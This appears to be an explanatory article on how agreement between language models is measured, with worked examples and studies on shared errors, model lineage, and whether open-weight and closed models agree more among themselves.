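# Agreement between language models from different developers, and whether open-weight and closed models form separate clusters

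## What it means for models to agree, and how models are grouped

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue or answer whatever a user types. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and many smaller organisations build such models, and users often ask several of them the same question. A panel is a group of models that answer the same question, with a rule such as majority vote for combining their answers. A judge is a model that grades or labels other outputs. Both arrangements appeal to people for the same reason as consulting a second doctor, whom they expect not to repeat the first one's mistakes.

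When five models give the same answer, they provide close to five independent reasons to believe it if each model errs for its own reasons, but only one if all five would have made the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites an estimate that nine leading models acting as judges carry about two votes' worth of independent information. Any such estimate depends on what counts as agreement and on which models are on the panel.

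### The table of items and models

Studies of agreement start from a table in which each row is an item, such as an exam question, a factual claim or a job application, and each column is a model. Each cell holds that model's output for that item. Most tables also have an answer key, a column of correct answers. To compare two models, a researcher computes a score from their columns. Several formulas exist for this score, and they can rank the same pairs of models differently.

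*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three tables of model responses. Two come from public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a fixed test. One holds the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other holds the answers of 71 models to 14,042. For the third table, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings, and the researchers labelled 450 of the pairings by hand.

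The leaderboard tables record classification, in which a model picks a label from a fixed list and two models' labels either match or don't. The résumé table records continuous prediction, in which the output is a score, a quantity or a probability. Ratings of 6.8 and 7.1 differ but agree for most purposes, so the comparison has to measure closeness. It also has to account for differences in how models use the scale. If one model rates every applicant two points higher than another does, the two may still put the applicants in the same order, and whether they agree depends on what the ratings are for.

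What counts as an error also depends on the task. On a multiple-choice question, an error is choosing the wrong option. For the résumé ratings, Kim and colleagues subtract the human rating from the model's, so an error has a size and a direction. They caution that judgements of résumés are subjective, which makes the human rating a stand-in for the truth.

### Same output, same correct output, same error

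Agreement between two models can mean giving the same output, giving the same correct output, or making the same error. The difference matters to someone who wants a second opinion.

Suppose model A answers 100 four-option questions and gets 80 right. A user wants another model to check A's answers and can choose between B, C and D, each of which also gets 80 right. B gives the same answer as A every time, including the mistakes. C misses the same 20 questions as A but always picks a different wrong option. D makes its 20 mistakes on questions that A got right.

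| Second model | Both right | Both wrong, same option | Both wrong, different options | One right, one wrong | Matching answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 of 100 |
| C | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 of 80 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 of 60 |

B is useless as a check. The user already knew that A is right 80% of the time, and the figure is still 80% when B gives the same answer. A match with C guarantees a correct answer, even though C shares as many correct answers with A as B does, because B repeats A's 20 errors and C doesn't. C doesn't help the user find the right answer to those 20 questions, but the mismatch warns the user to look further. D matches A least often, and a match with D is as trustworthy as a match with C.

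Real pairs are less extreme than B, though some come close. On the 71-model leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. The researchers score pairs on joint mistakes because two accurate models will match on most questions just by being right. Shared errors also distort grading, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model under test marks that mistake as correct. In their data, this led judges to overrate models less accurate than themselves.

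When a question has only two possible answers, two models that both get it wrong must give the same wrong answer. Gorbett and colleagues study this case by having models judge fixed claims true or false, and they use "false agreement" to mean that two models both accept the same false claim. How often this happens depends on how much the models' errors overlap, as well as on their accuracy. If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, the figure is 5%. Using one model to check the other would then miss ten times as many errors, even though neither model's accuracy has changed.

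People with real questions seldom have an answer key, and without one they can't tell whether two models that agree are both right or both wrong. Gorbett and colleagues partly address this by asking models about opposed claims, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In their illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. Those 6 shared errors can be detected without an answer key because both models contradict themselves. In the other 4, at least one model is consistent but wrong, so a check for contradictions in both models misses the shared error.

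Answer keys also have faults. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions, and found seven questions on which at least 36 models picked the same supposedly wrong option. On six of the seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Bradley regards such questions as exceptions. Still, a count of shared errors will include a few questions that the models got right, and the best place to look for them is among the questions where the most models chose the same option against the key.

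When a task has no correct answer, agreement can only be measured by how similar the outputs are. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had 18 models rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, and kept the top fifth of each ranking. On the median document, with 70 sentences, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 each chose 14 and had 8.7 in common. Two human readers, with their selections cut to the same number of sentences, had 4.1 in common. The position and length of the chosen sentences would by themselves produce about two thirds of the models' overlap, so the overlap must be corrected for these factors before it means much. The remaining overlap is evidence that the models judge importance similarly, but it does not show whether Claude would catch GPT's mistakes.

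### Developers, families and lineages

A set of 71 models contains 2,485 pairs, and a set of 349 contains more than 60,000. To find patterns in so many scores, researchers group models by a shared trait and compare pairs within a group with pairs from different groups. The traits overlap, and studies do not always use the same names for them.

A developer is the organisation that trains and releases a model. A family is a line of models from one developer, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. One developer can have several families, as Google does with Gemini and Gemma. A study that compares pairs of models within and across families may therefore group the same models differently from a study that compares developers.

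Models within a family can be grouped more finely by their base model. Developers create a base model by pretraining a network on a huge quantity of text. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller, more selective body of material, to make the versions that people use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process for a family from the Allen Institute for AI. One base model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, also called weights) was made into a Think version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, an Instruct version that answers directly, and a set of RL-Zero versions for research on reinforcement learning. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the base stage took about 47 of the 56 days of training. By that measure, two versions of one base model share most of their training. Models that share only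 an architecture are less closely related, since two networks with the same design can learn entirely different parameters.

Lineage is the descent of one model from another, and the two models can come from different developers. According to Google's *Gemma 4*, outside developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Gemma, including BgGPT, a Bulgarian-first model from the research institute INSAIT. Grouping models by developer would separate BgGPT from Gemma, even though BgGPT descends from Gemma.

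A model can also descend from another by learning from its outputs, without reusing its weights. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to mimic a more capable "teacher". *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) explains that Google pretrained Gemma 3 this way.

Outsiders cannot always trace a model's lineage. Kim and colleagues had each model's base architecture for the 349-model leaderboard, where the models are open, but not consistently for their other two tables, which include many proprietary models. Sometimes shared wrong answers suggest a connection. On the 71-model leaderboard, a Llama model that reads images and an earlier text-only Llama gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed, which is consistent with Meta having built the later model on the earlier one. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave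 the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two. Two separately trained networks seem very unlikely to match so closely, but agreement alone cannot show which came from which, or whether both came from something else.

### Open-weight and closed models

Release type is whether a model is open-weight or closed. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it. The developer of a closed model withholds the parameters, so users can reach the model only through the developer's service or a host's. Release type does not depend on how a researcher accesses the model, so an open-weight model queried through a hosting company is still open-weight.

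In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) set a somewhat stricter standard for open-weight releases. Besides the complete weights, the developer must supply the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to obtain the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. They define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text.

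The results listed under a closed model's name may come from a language model combined with filters, web search and instructions that the provider adds out of the user's sight. The system may also change while its name stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which scores shifted by as much as 60% when OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. If a researcher tests two closed models months apart, an update could lower their agreement as easily as a lasting difference between them. A researcher can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it again.

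A model can have open weights without open training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Olmo 3 belongs to a smaller class that Ettinger and colleagues call fully open, because they published its training data, code and intermediate stages along with the final weights. If two open-weight models make the same mistakes, outsiders usually cannot check whether both learned from the same documents.

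The same developer may release both open-weight and closed models. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry, lists Google's Gemma 3 27B as open-weight and its Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as closed. Google says it built the open-weight Gemma 4 from the same research and technology as the closed Gemini 3. OpenAI, whose flagship models are closed, released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes a fine-tuning process similar to that of o4-mini, a closed model, and reports that gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini on core reasoning tests.

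Alibaba's Max line includes both open-weight and closed models. Qwen3.8-Max, which came out in August 2026, was the first Max model whose weights Alibaba released, according to the Korean PyTorch forum's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Three months later, Alibaba launched its successor, Qwen4-Max, and kept the weights closed, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). The company plans to release the weights of smaller Qwen4 models.

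Publishing a model's weights does not change what the network computes. If open-weight models do agree more with one another than with closed ones, the cause has to be something else that tends to go with release type, such as size, ability, training data or the extra components around a closed system. These crossover models let researchers compare open and closed models from the same developer, which holds some of those factors constant, though seldom all. For example, Alibaba redesigned the network between Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max, so a difference between their answers could come from the new design rather than the decision to withhold the weights.

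## Measuring agreement on classification tasks

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 900 right. They are both right on 840 questions and both wrong on 40. On 30 of those 40, they choose the same wrong option.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 840 | 60 |
| A wrong | 60 | 40 |

A researcher could correctly report the agreement between A and B as 87%, 75%, 0.83, 0.33 or 0.30, depending on the formula. The figure doesn't mean much unless the reader knows which formula the researcher used.

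### Matching labels

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two models give the same output. A and B match on 840 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so their raw agreement is 87%. Raw agreement can be calculated without an answer key, and it shows how often the second model will contradict the first. But accuracy alone accounts for most of it. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would match on about 81% of the questions, and two with 95% accuracy would match on about 90%, which is higher than the figure for A and B.

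Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. To calculate the expected agreement, a researcher multiplies the share of items to which the first model gives a label by the share to which the second model gives it, then adds up the results for all labels. If A and B each choose each of the four letters a quarter of the time, expected agreement is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.25. With an observed agreement of 0.87, kappa is (0.87 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.83.

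That is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because the baseline is very low. It is the agreement expected from two models that pick letters at their usual rates without regard to the question. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would have a kappa of 0.75. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also object that the letters on a multiple-choice test have no fixed meaning. The test writer could shuffle the options, so it makes little sense to base a correction on how often a model picks "C". Kappa on labels is better suited to a task such as sorting speeches by whether they discuss taxes, where a label means the same thing on every item.

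### Matching right and wrong marks

Error consistency applies the kappa formula to right/wrong marks instead of labels. Geirhos and colleagues devised it in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. The observed agreement is now the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, which is 88% for A and B. The expected agreement depends only on the two accuracies:

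expected = accuracy₁ × accuracy₂ + (1 − accuracy₁) × (1 − accuracy₂)

If their errors were independent, A and B would be expected to agree on 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82, of the items. Their error consistency is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. This means that A and B show a third of the possible agreement beyond what their accuracies alone would predict.

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros, here with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is also known as the Matthews correlation. In terms of the table of counts,

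phi = (both right × both wrong − only A right × only B right) / √(A right × A wrong × B right × B wrong)

For A and B, the numerator of phi is 840 × 40 − 60 × 60, or 30,000, and the denominator is 90,000, so phi is 0.33. This equals their error consistency because A and B are equally accurate. If one model instead gets 900 questions right and the other gets 700, and the weaker model misses every question the stronger one misses, phi is 0.51 and error consistency is 0.41. These are the highest values possible at those accuracies. A modest score between a strong and a weak model can therefore occur even when the weaker model also misses every question the stronger one misses.

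Both measures also leave out which wrong option the models chose. A and B would score 0.33 whether they gave the same answer to all 40 questions they both got wrong or to none.

### Matching wrong answers

Error agreement is the share of jointly missed questions on which the two models give the same wrong answer. For A and B it is 30 out of 40, or 75%. A question with k options has k − 1 wrong ones, so two models that pick among them at random will agree 1/(k − 1) of the time. That is one third with four options and one ninth with ten. With two options it is always 1, so the measure is uninformative. This chance rate assumes that models are equally likely to pick each wrong option, which is rarely true of real questions.

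When a test mixes questions with different numbers of options, the chance rate is an average across the questions. The 349-model leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used has questions with three to ten options, mostly ten, and they put its chance rate at 0.127. Error agreement there averaged 0.42 across pairs of models. The average on the 71-model leaderboard was higher, at 0.60, but its questions have only four options, so its chance rate is also higher. Rescaling both averages as kappa does, so that 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, gives roughly 0.34 and 0.40.

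Error agreement doesn't measure how often two models are wrong on the same questions. Two models that miss only four of the same questions, and give the same wrong answer to three of them, score 75%, the same as A and B.

### CAPA

Goel and colleagues wanted one measure that corrects for accuracy, distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probabilities that models assign to the options. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as kappa, with new definitions of the two terms:

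observed = average over questions of the sum, over options, of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

expected = m₁ × m₂ + (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) × average over questions of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here p₁(option) is the probability the first model gives to an option, and m₁ is the average probability it gives to the correct option. The observed term is how often the two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answers from its own probabilities. The expected term has one part for two independent models both choosing the correct option and another for both choosing the same wrong one.

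If the probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can assign 1 to the option a model chose and 0 to the rest. For A and B, the observed term is then the raw agreement, 0.87. The expected term is 0.81 + 0.01 × ⅓, or about 0.813, and CAPA is 0.30. CAPA would be 0.36 if A and B had matched on all 40 shared errors, and 0.14 if they had matched on none. On two-option questions, CAPA computed from choices equals error consistency, because two models that are both wrong must have chosen the same option.

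Probabilities matter most when models are unsure. Suppose that on a two-option question, model A gives the first option a probability of 0.51, model B gives it 0.49, and model C gives it 0.99. A and B choose different options, although their probabilities are almost the same. A and C choose the same option, but C is far more confident. The observed term is about 0.50 for A and B and 0.51 for A and C, so CAPA barely distinguishes the two pairs.

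A low CAPA does not prove that two models have different probabilities, because even two identical models can have a CAPA of 0. Suppose two copies of a model both give 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of the other three on every question. The observed and expected terms are then both 0.52, so CAPA is 0. Random draws from the two copies would match no more often than draws from independent models with the same accuracy.

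Anyone running an open-weight model can see the probability it assigns to each label, but a closed model's developer may not provide these probabilities. If a researcher measured agreement with probabilities for open-weight pairs and only the chosen labels for closed pairs, any difference between the groups might come from the different measures. Using the chosen labels for every pair avoids this problem.

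In CAPA's version for free-form answers, Goel and colleagues count identical answers as matches and reduce the expected term to the product of the two accuracies, because independent models would almost never give the same wrong answer when the possible answers are unlimited. With the counts for A and B, this version gives 0.32.

### What each number is good for

| Measure | A and B | Independent models, also 90% accurate | What it leaves out |
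|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 87% | 81% | Matches due to accuracy or luck |
| Cohen's kappa on labels | 0.83 | 0.75 | Matches due to accuracy |
| Error consistency | 0.33 | 0 | Which wrong option each model chose |
| Phi | 0.33 | 0 | Which wrong option each model chose |
| Error agreement | 75% | 33% | How often both models are wrong |
| CAPA, from choices | 0.30 | 0 | Whether the excess comes from joint errors or matching wrong options |

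The measures can rank two pairs of models in opposite orders. A second hypothetical pair, C and D, also get 900 questions right each. They miss 70 questions in common but choose the same wrong option on only 25 of them. Their error consistency is 0.67, twice that of A and B, because they fail on mostly the same questions, but their error agreement is only 36%, close to chance. This makes D a poor backup for questions that C can't answer. The pair is more useful than A and B when a mismatch is treated as a warning, since C and D contradict each other on 45 of the 70 questions they both miss.

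For a user who trusts an answer when two models match, the number of matching errors matters more than any of these scores. A and B match 870 times, and 30 of those matches (3.4%) are wrong. If two independent models were as accurate as A and B, about 0.4% of their matches would be wrong. Raw agreement between A and B is only six points above the independent level, but their matching answers are eight times as likely to be wrong.

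### Rare labels

Kappa depends on how common each label is. Suppose two models label 1,000 texts yes or no and agree on 87% of them. If each model labels half the texts yes, expected agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.74. If each labels only 10% of the texts yes, expected agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.28, although the models still disagree on 13% of the texts.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies by hand. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with any number of raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels. When the three researchers labelled texts about fiscal policy, pairs agreed 88% of the time on average, and alpha was 0.73. On commercial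 issues, pairs agreed slightly more often (90%), but alpha was only 0.37 because few texts had the positive label. With so few texts, changing a single label can change alpha a lot.

Panels of models show the same effect. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), three models classified the links between steps of arguments, and alpha was 0.75 for mathematical arguments but 0.55 for legal ones. One label, inference, dominates the legal arguments, which lowers alpha even if the models agree just as often. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the models disagree more about legal arguments than mathematical ones.

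Error consistency has the same sensitivity, but to accuracy rather than label frequency. Suppose that exactly one of two equally accurate models is right on 12% of questions. Error consistency is 0.76 if both models have 50% accuracy, 0.33 at 90%, and slightly below zero at 94%, where the models have no errors in common. The correction works as intended in each case, but a reader needs the four counts behind each score, not just the score, to tell whether the overlap or the accuracy changed.

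### Few shared errors

Error agreement is hard to measure for accurate models because they share few errors. Even with 40 shared errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error agreement of A and B runs from roughly 60% to 86%. Two models with 98% accuracy each miss 20 questions out of 1,000, and if their errors were independent, they would share fewer than one on average. At that rate, a researcher would need about 100,000 questions to expect 40 shared errors.

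Measures that use every question have this problem too, since the excess agreement still depends on the same few errors. With accuracies held fixed, one more shared error would raise error consistency by about 0.01 for A and B, and by 0.05 for the pair with 98% accuracy.

Questions with a faulty answer key, like those Bradley found, also matter more when models share few errors. Five such questions among 1,000 would add as many as five matching "errors" to every pair of accurate models. Those five would hardly affect a pair that shares 200 errors, but they could make up half the errors of a pair that shares ten. Harder questions produce more errors to compare, but they also make models more likely to fail together just because the questions are hard.

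### A model's agreement with itself

A model may give different answers to the same question. Most systems choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Rewording the prompt can also change the answer, even when the meaning stays the same.

In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) gave two small, older models 20 equivalent instructions for sorting 500 questions by the type of answer they called for. With temperature at zero, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the wording, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39% to 76%. Rewording the questions themselves has a similar effect. According to *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question and all five paraphrases of it only about 70% to 85% of the time.

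Models differ considerably in how consistently they answer when given the same input repeatedly. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open-weight models ten times on the same texts at temperature 1. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 11% of the texts where the three human coders had agreed and on 41% of those where they had disagreed. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 1% and 2%. Among more recent closed models, *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa between repeated runs of 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5, though on only 30 questions. Consistency also depends on the task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that when models acted as judges on one benchmark of open-ended conversations, even the most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61% of cases.

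Unsteadiness puts a ceiling on agreement between models. If the runs vary independently, then on average

agreement between A and B ≤ √(A's agreement with itself × B's agreement with itself)

where a model's agreement with itself is the rate at which two of its runs match. If one model matches itself 90% of the time and another 80%, they can match each other at most about 85% of the time. An observed agreement of 80% would then be close to the maximum, while the same 80% between two perfectly steady models would reflect real differences in their answers. The ceiling can be higher than the less steady model's agreement with itself, because a steady partner may always give the answer that the unsteady one gives most often. The formula need not hold when both models receive the same sequence of reworded prompts, since a change of wording may push them in the same direction.

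In a table comparing many pairs of models, a model whose labels vary between runs will have low agreement with every other model, which can be mistaken for independent judgment. Running each model several times and comparing the most common answers removes much of this noise. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*, each model gave the same label in all three runs on 81% to 89% of items. All three models' most common labels matched on 79% of items, so the models agreed with one another almost as often as they agreed with themselves.

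A model can give consistent answers and still be wrong. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), models grading tutoring conversations had kappas of 0.89 to 0.97 with their own repeated runs but only 0.56 to 0.75 with human graders. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions in sets of 50. The most consistent frontier model was highly consistent in 77% of its sets for the science test, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Repeated runs reduce random variation but don't correct mistakes that a model makes every time.

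### Political texts with no answer key

Error consistency, phi, error agreement and CAPA all need an answer key. Social scientists who use models to label texts often have no key that everyone accepts, so they can use only raw agreement, kappa and alpha.

Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025) used 15 open-weight and closed models to relabel data from 14 published political science studies, which had originally been labelled by people or older machine-learning systems. After correction for chance, the models' agreement with the original labels was low. Their agreement with one another was only moderate, though higher among larger models. When the researchers reran the original analyses with the models' labels, the results varied widely and often changed a study's conclusions. On tasks where the models agreed more with one another, they also tended to agree more with the original labels.

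Low agreement with the original labels could mean that the models are wrong, that the labels are wrong, or that the texts allow more than one reading. Nakamura and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by also measuring how much people agree with one another. They gave the same written rules to 13 models and three human coders, the researchers themselves, for their own set of 14 studies. On the seven studies where the people agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an average alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the people's average alpha with one another was 0.28, and the same models had average alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. On those seven studies, these models therefore agreed with the human coders at least as well as the coders agreed with one another, even though an alpha of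 0.4 is far below the usual target of 0.8.

Models also tended to disagree on the same texts as people. In the studies with higher human agreement, the published averages imply that two of the 13 models agreed, on average, about 92% of the time when the three people were unanimous and 73% of the time when they were split. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited specialists with doctorates in political science for two of the studies. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed most and 60% of the time where the models agreed least.

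Ambiguity is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether clearer instructions would help. For a study of advice to American presidents during international crises, they wrote more explicit rules for what to include and how to treat mixed cases. Agreement among the three people, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the people. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions.

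## Measuring agreement on numerical and probability predictions

Suppose three models estimate how much of each of five office tasks an AI system could do. Model A's scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Model B scores every task 0.3 higher than A does. Model C's scores are 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, which are all within 0.1 of A's but rank the tasks slightly differently.

An employer who automates the tasks one at a time, most suitable first, would follow the same order using A's scores or B's. An employer who automates every task that scores above 0.5 would automate three tasks using B's scores and none using A's or C's.

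### Order and level

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = average of (x − mean of x) × (y − mean of y) / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The formula subtracts each model's average score, so if model B scores every item 0.3 higher than model A, their correlation is still 1. Spearman's correlation, or rho, is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores. It equals 1 whenever two models put the items in the same order.

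The mean absolute difference is the average size of the gap between two models' scores. It is 0.30 for A and B, and 0.08 for A and C. A small difference doesn't always mean the models agree. A model that scored every task 0.4 would differ from A by only 0.14 on average, but its scores would be no help in choosing between tasks.

Quadratic-weighted kappa suits scores on a scale with ordered steps. It is Cohen's kappa with each disagreement weighted by its squared size, so a gap of 0.6 counts 36 times as much as a gap of 0.1:

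weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference on the same item) / (average squared difference on randomly paired items)

For A and B, the two averages are 0.09 and 0.13, and weighted kappa is 0.31.

Intraclass correlation (ICC) can measure agreement among any number of models at once. It divides the variation in scores into three parts. Item variance comes from differences between items that the models agree on. Model variance comes from some models giving higher scores overall than others. Residual variance comes from differences between models that are specific to particular items.

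absolute-agreement ICC = item variance / (item variance + model variance + residual variance)

consistency ICC = item variance / (item variance + residual variance)

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses the consistency version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), often called ICC(3,1), to test whether human and model judges agree on which responses are better. It uses the absolute version, often called ICC(2,1), to test whether they also use the scale in the same way.

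| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.80 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.80 |
| Consistency ICC | 1 | 0.80 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Models' average scores sometimes differ too little to matter. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen graded answers on a scale from 0 to 4. The grades from each pair of models correlated at about 0.90. GPT's average grade was 2.16 and Qianwen's was 1.99. This difference was statistically significant but would seldom change a student's result except near a pass mark.

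Every measure in the table except the mean absolute difference also depends on how much the items vary. Suppose two models' scores each equal an item's true score plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.16, the models correlate at 0.80. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.08, the correlation falls to 0.50, although the typical gap between the models' scores is the same.

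### Eight models score civil service tasks

*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) extracted 2.7 million tasks from British civil service job adverts and had eight models estimate the share of each task that current AI systems could perform, in steps of 0.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite are closed, and the other six are open-weight.

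Weighted kappa averaged 0.69 across pairs of models, Krippendorff's alpha for all eight models together was 0.67, and the absolute-agreement ICC was 0.69. Spearman's rho, which ignores differences in level, averaged 0.76. The researchers conclude that the models agree fairly well on which tasks AI could do more of, but only moderately on how much it could do.

The averages hide a larger difference for one model. Sonnet's average score was 0.27, while the other models' averages ran from 0.37 to 0.44.

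| Pair | Difference in average score | Spearman's rho | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet and GLM-5 | 0.09 | 0.871 | 0.758 |
| Sonnet and Qwen3 | 0.16 | 0.820 | 0.576 |
| Sonnet and Nova 2 Lite | 0.15 | 0.746 | 0.524 |
| Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick | 0.16 | 0.736 | 0.511 |
| Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.749 | 0.755 |

Qwen is much closer to Llama than to Sonnet by weighted kappa, but closer to Sonnet by rank correlation. Sonnet's lower scores can account for this difference. Based on the averages and standard deviations that Ledingham and colleagues report, adding 0.16 to all of Sonnet's scores would raise its kappa with Qwen from 0.58 to about 0.81, above the figure for Qwen and Llama.

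Sonnet's average kappa with the other seven models is the lowest of the eight, but its average rank correlation is the second highest. Grouping the models by kappa would probably make Sonnet an outlier, while grouping them by rank correlation would put it near the centre.

Sonnet agrees most closely with GLM-5, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on both measures. Sonnet's kappa with Nova 2 Lite, the only other closed model, is among its lowest, but one closed pair is too little evidence to judge whether models of the same release type generally agree more.

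The study also compares models with their own predecessors. When Llama 3 70B and the original Nova Lite scored a sample of the same tasks, their average scores were about 0.1 lower than their successors'. At the level of whole roles, the old and new Llama models correlated at 0.54 and the old and new Nova models at 0.36. Two current models from different developers correlated at 0.68, so a model's generation mattered more than its developer for these scores.

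Some disagreements came from different readings of the instructions. For "photocopying and scanning documents", GPT-OSS, Qwen and GLM-5 gave 0, because someone has to operate the machine, and Sonnet gave 0.1. Nemotron gave 0.6, Nova and Ministral 0.9, and Llama 1. The average was 0.44, but none of the eight models gave a score between 0.1 and 0.6.

Fifteen specialists in AI tools for the civil service also disagreed when they scored 71 tasks with the same rubric, with an alpha of only 0.36. The models' average score correlated at 0.89 with the specialists' average and was 0.04 lower. The models' higher alpha shows that they agree more with each other in applying the rubric than the specialists do, but it doesn't show that they apply it more accurately.

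### When clear rules don't produce the same numbers

Models can disagree most on a task with explicit rules, which suggests that ambiguous instructions are not always the main cause of disagreement. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven inexpensive models from different developers score 1,946 transcripts of calls in which companies discuss their earnings with analysts. Across 13 measures, the average rank correlation between models was 0.52. The correlation was highest for sentiment, at 0.85. It was lowest, at 0.23, for a counting task in which models divided the number of names, dates, amounts and other specific items by the number of words.

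The models failed at both parts of the calculation. The median count of specific items was 12 for the OpenAI model and 100 for the Google model. The word totals ranged from a tenth to more than twice the true number. When the researchers substituted the true word counts, the average correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.47. Much of the disagreement therefore came from arithmetic errors rather than different criteria for what counts as specific.

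The models also interpreted some calls differently. In one call, managers of the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. The OpenAI model scored the call 0.75 for political risk because of that discussion, while the Qwen model mentioned the tariffs but scored the call 0. The Qwen and Anthropic models gave a political risk score of exactly 0 to more than 99% of calls. Scores that hardly vary can't show a meaningful correlation, so Boustanifar and Mansouri left both models out of their analysis of political risk. The average correlation for that measure therefore omits the two models whose scores differed most from the rest.

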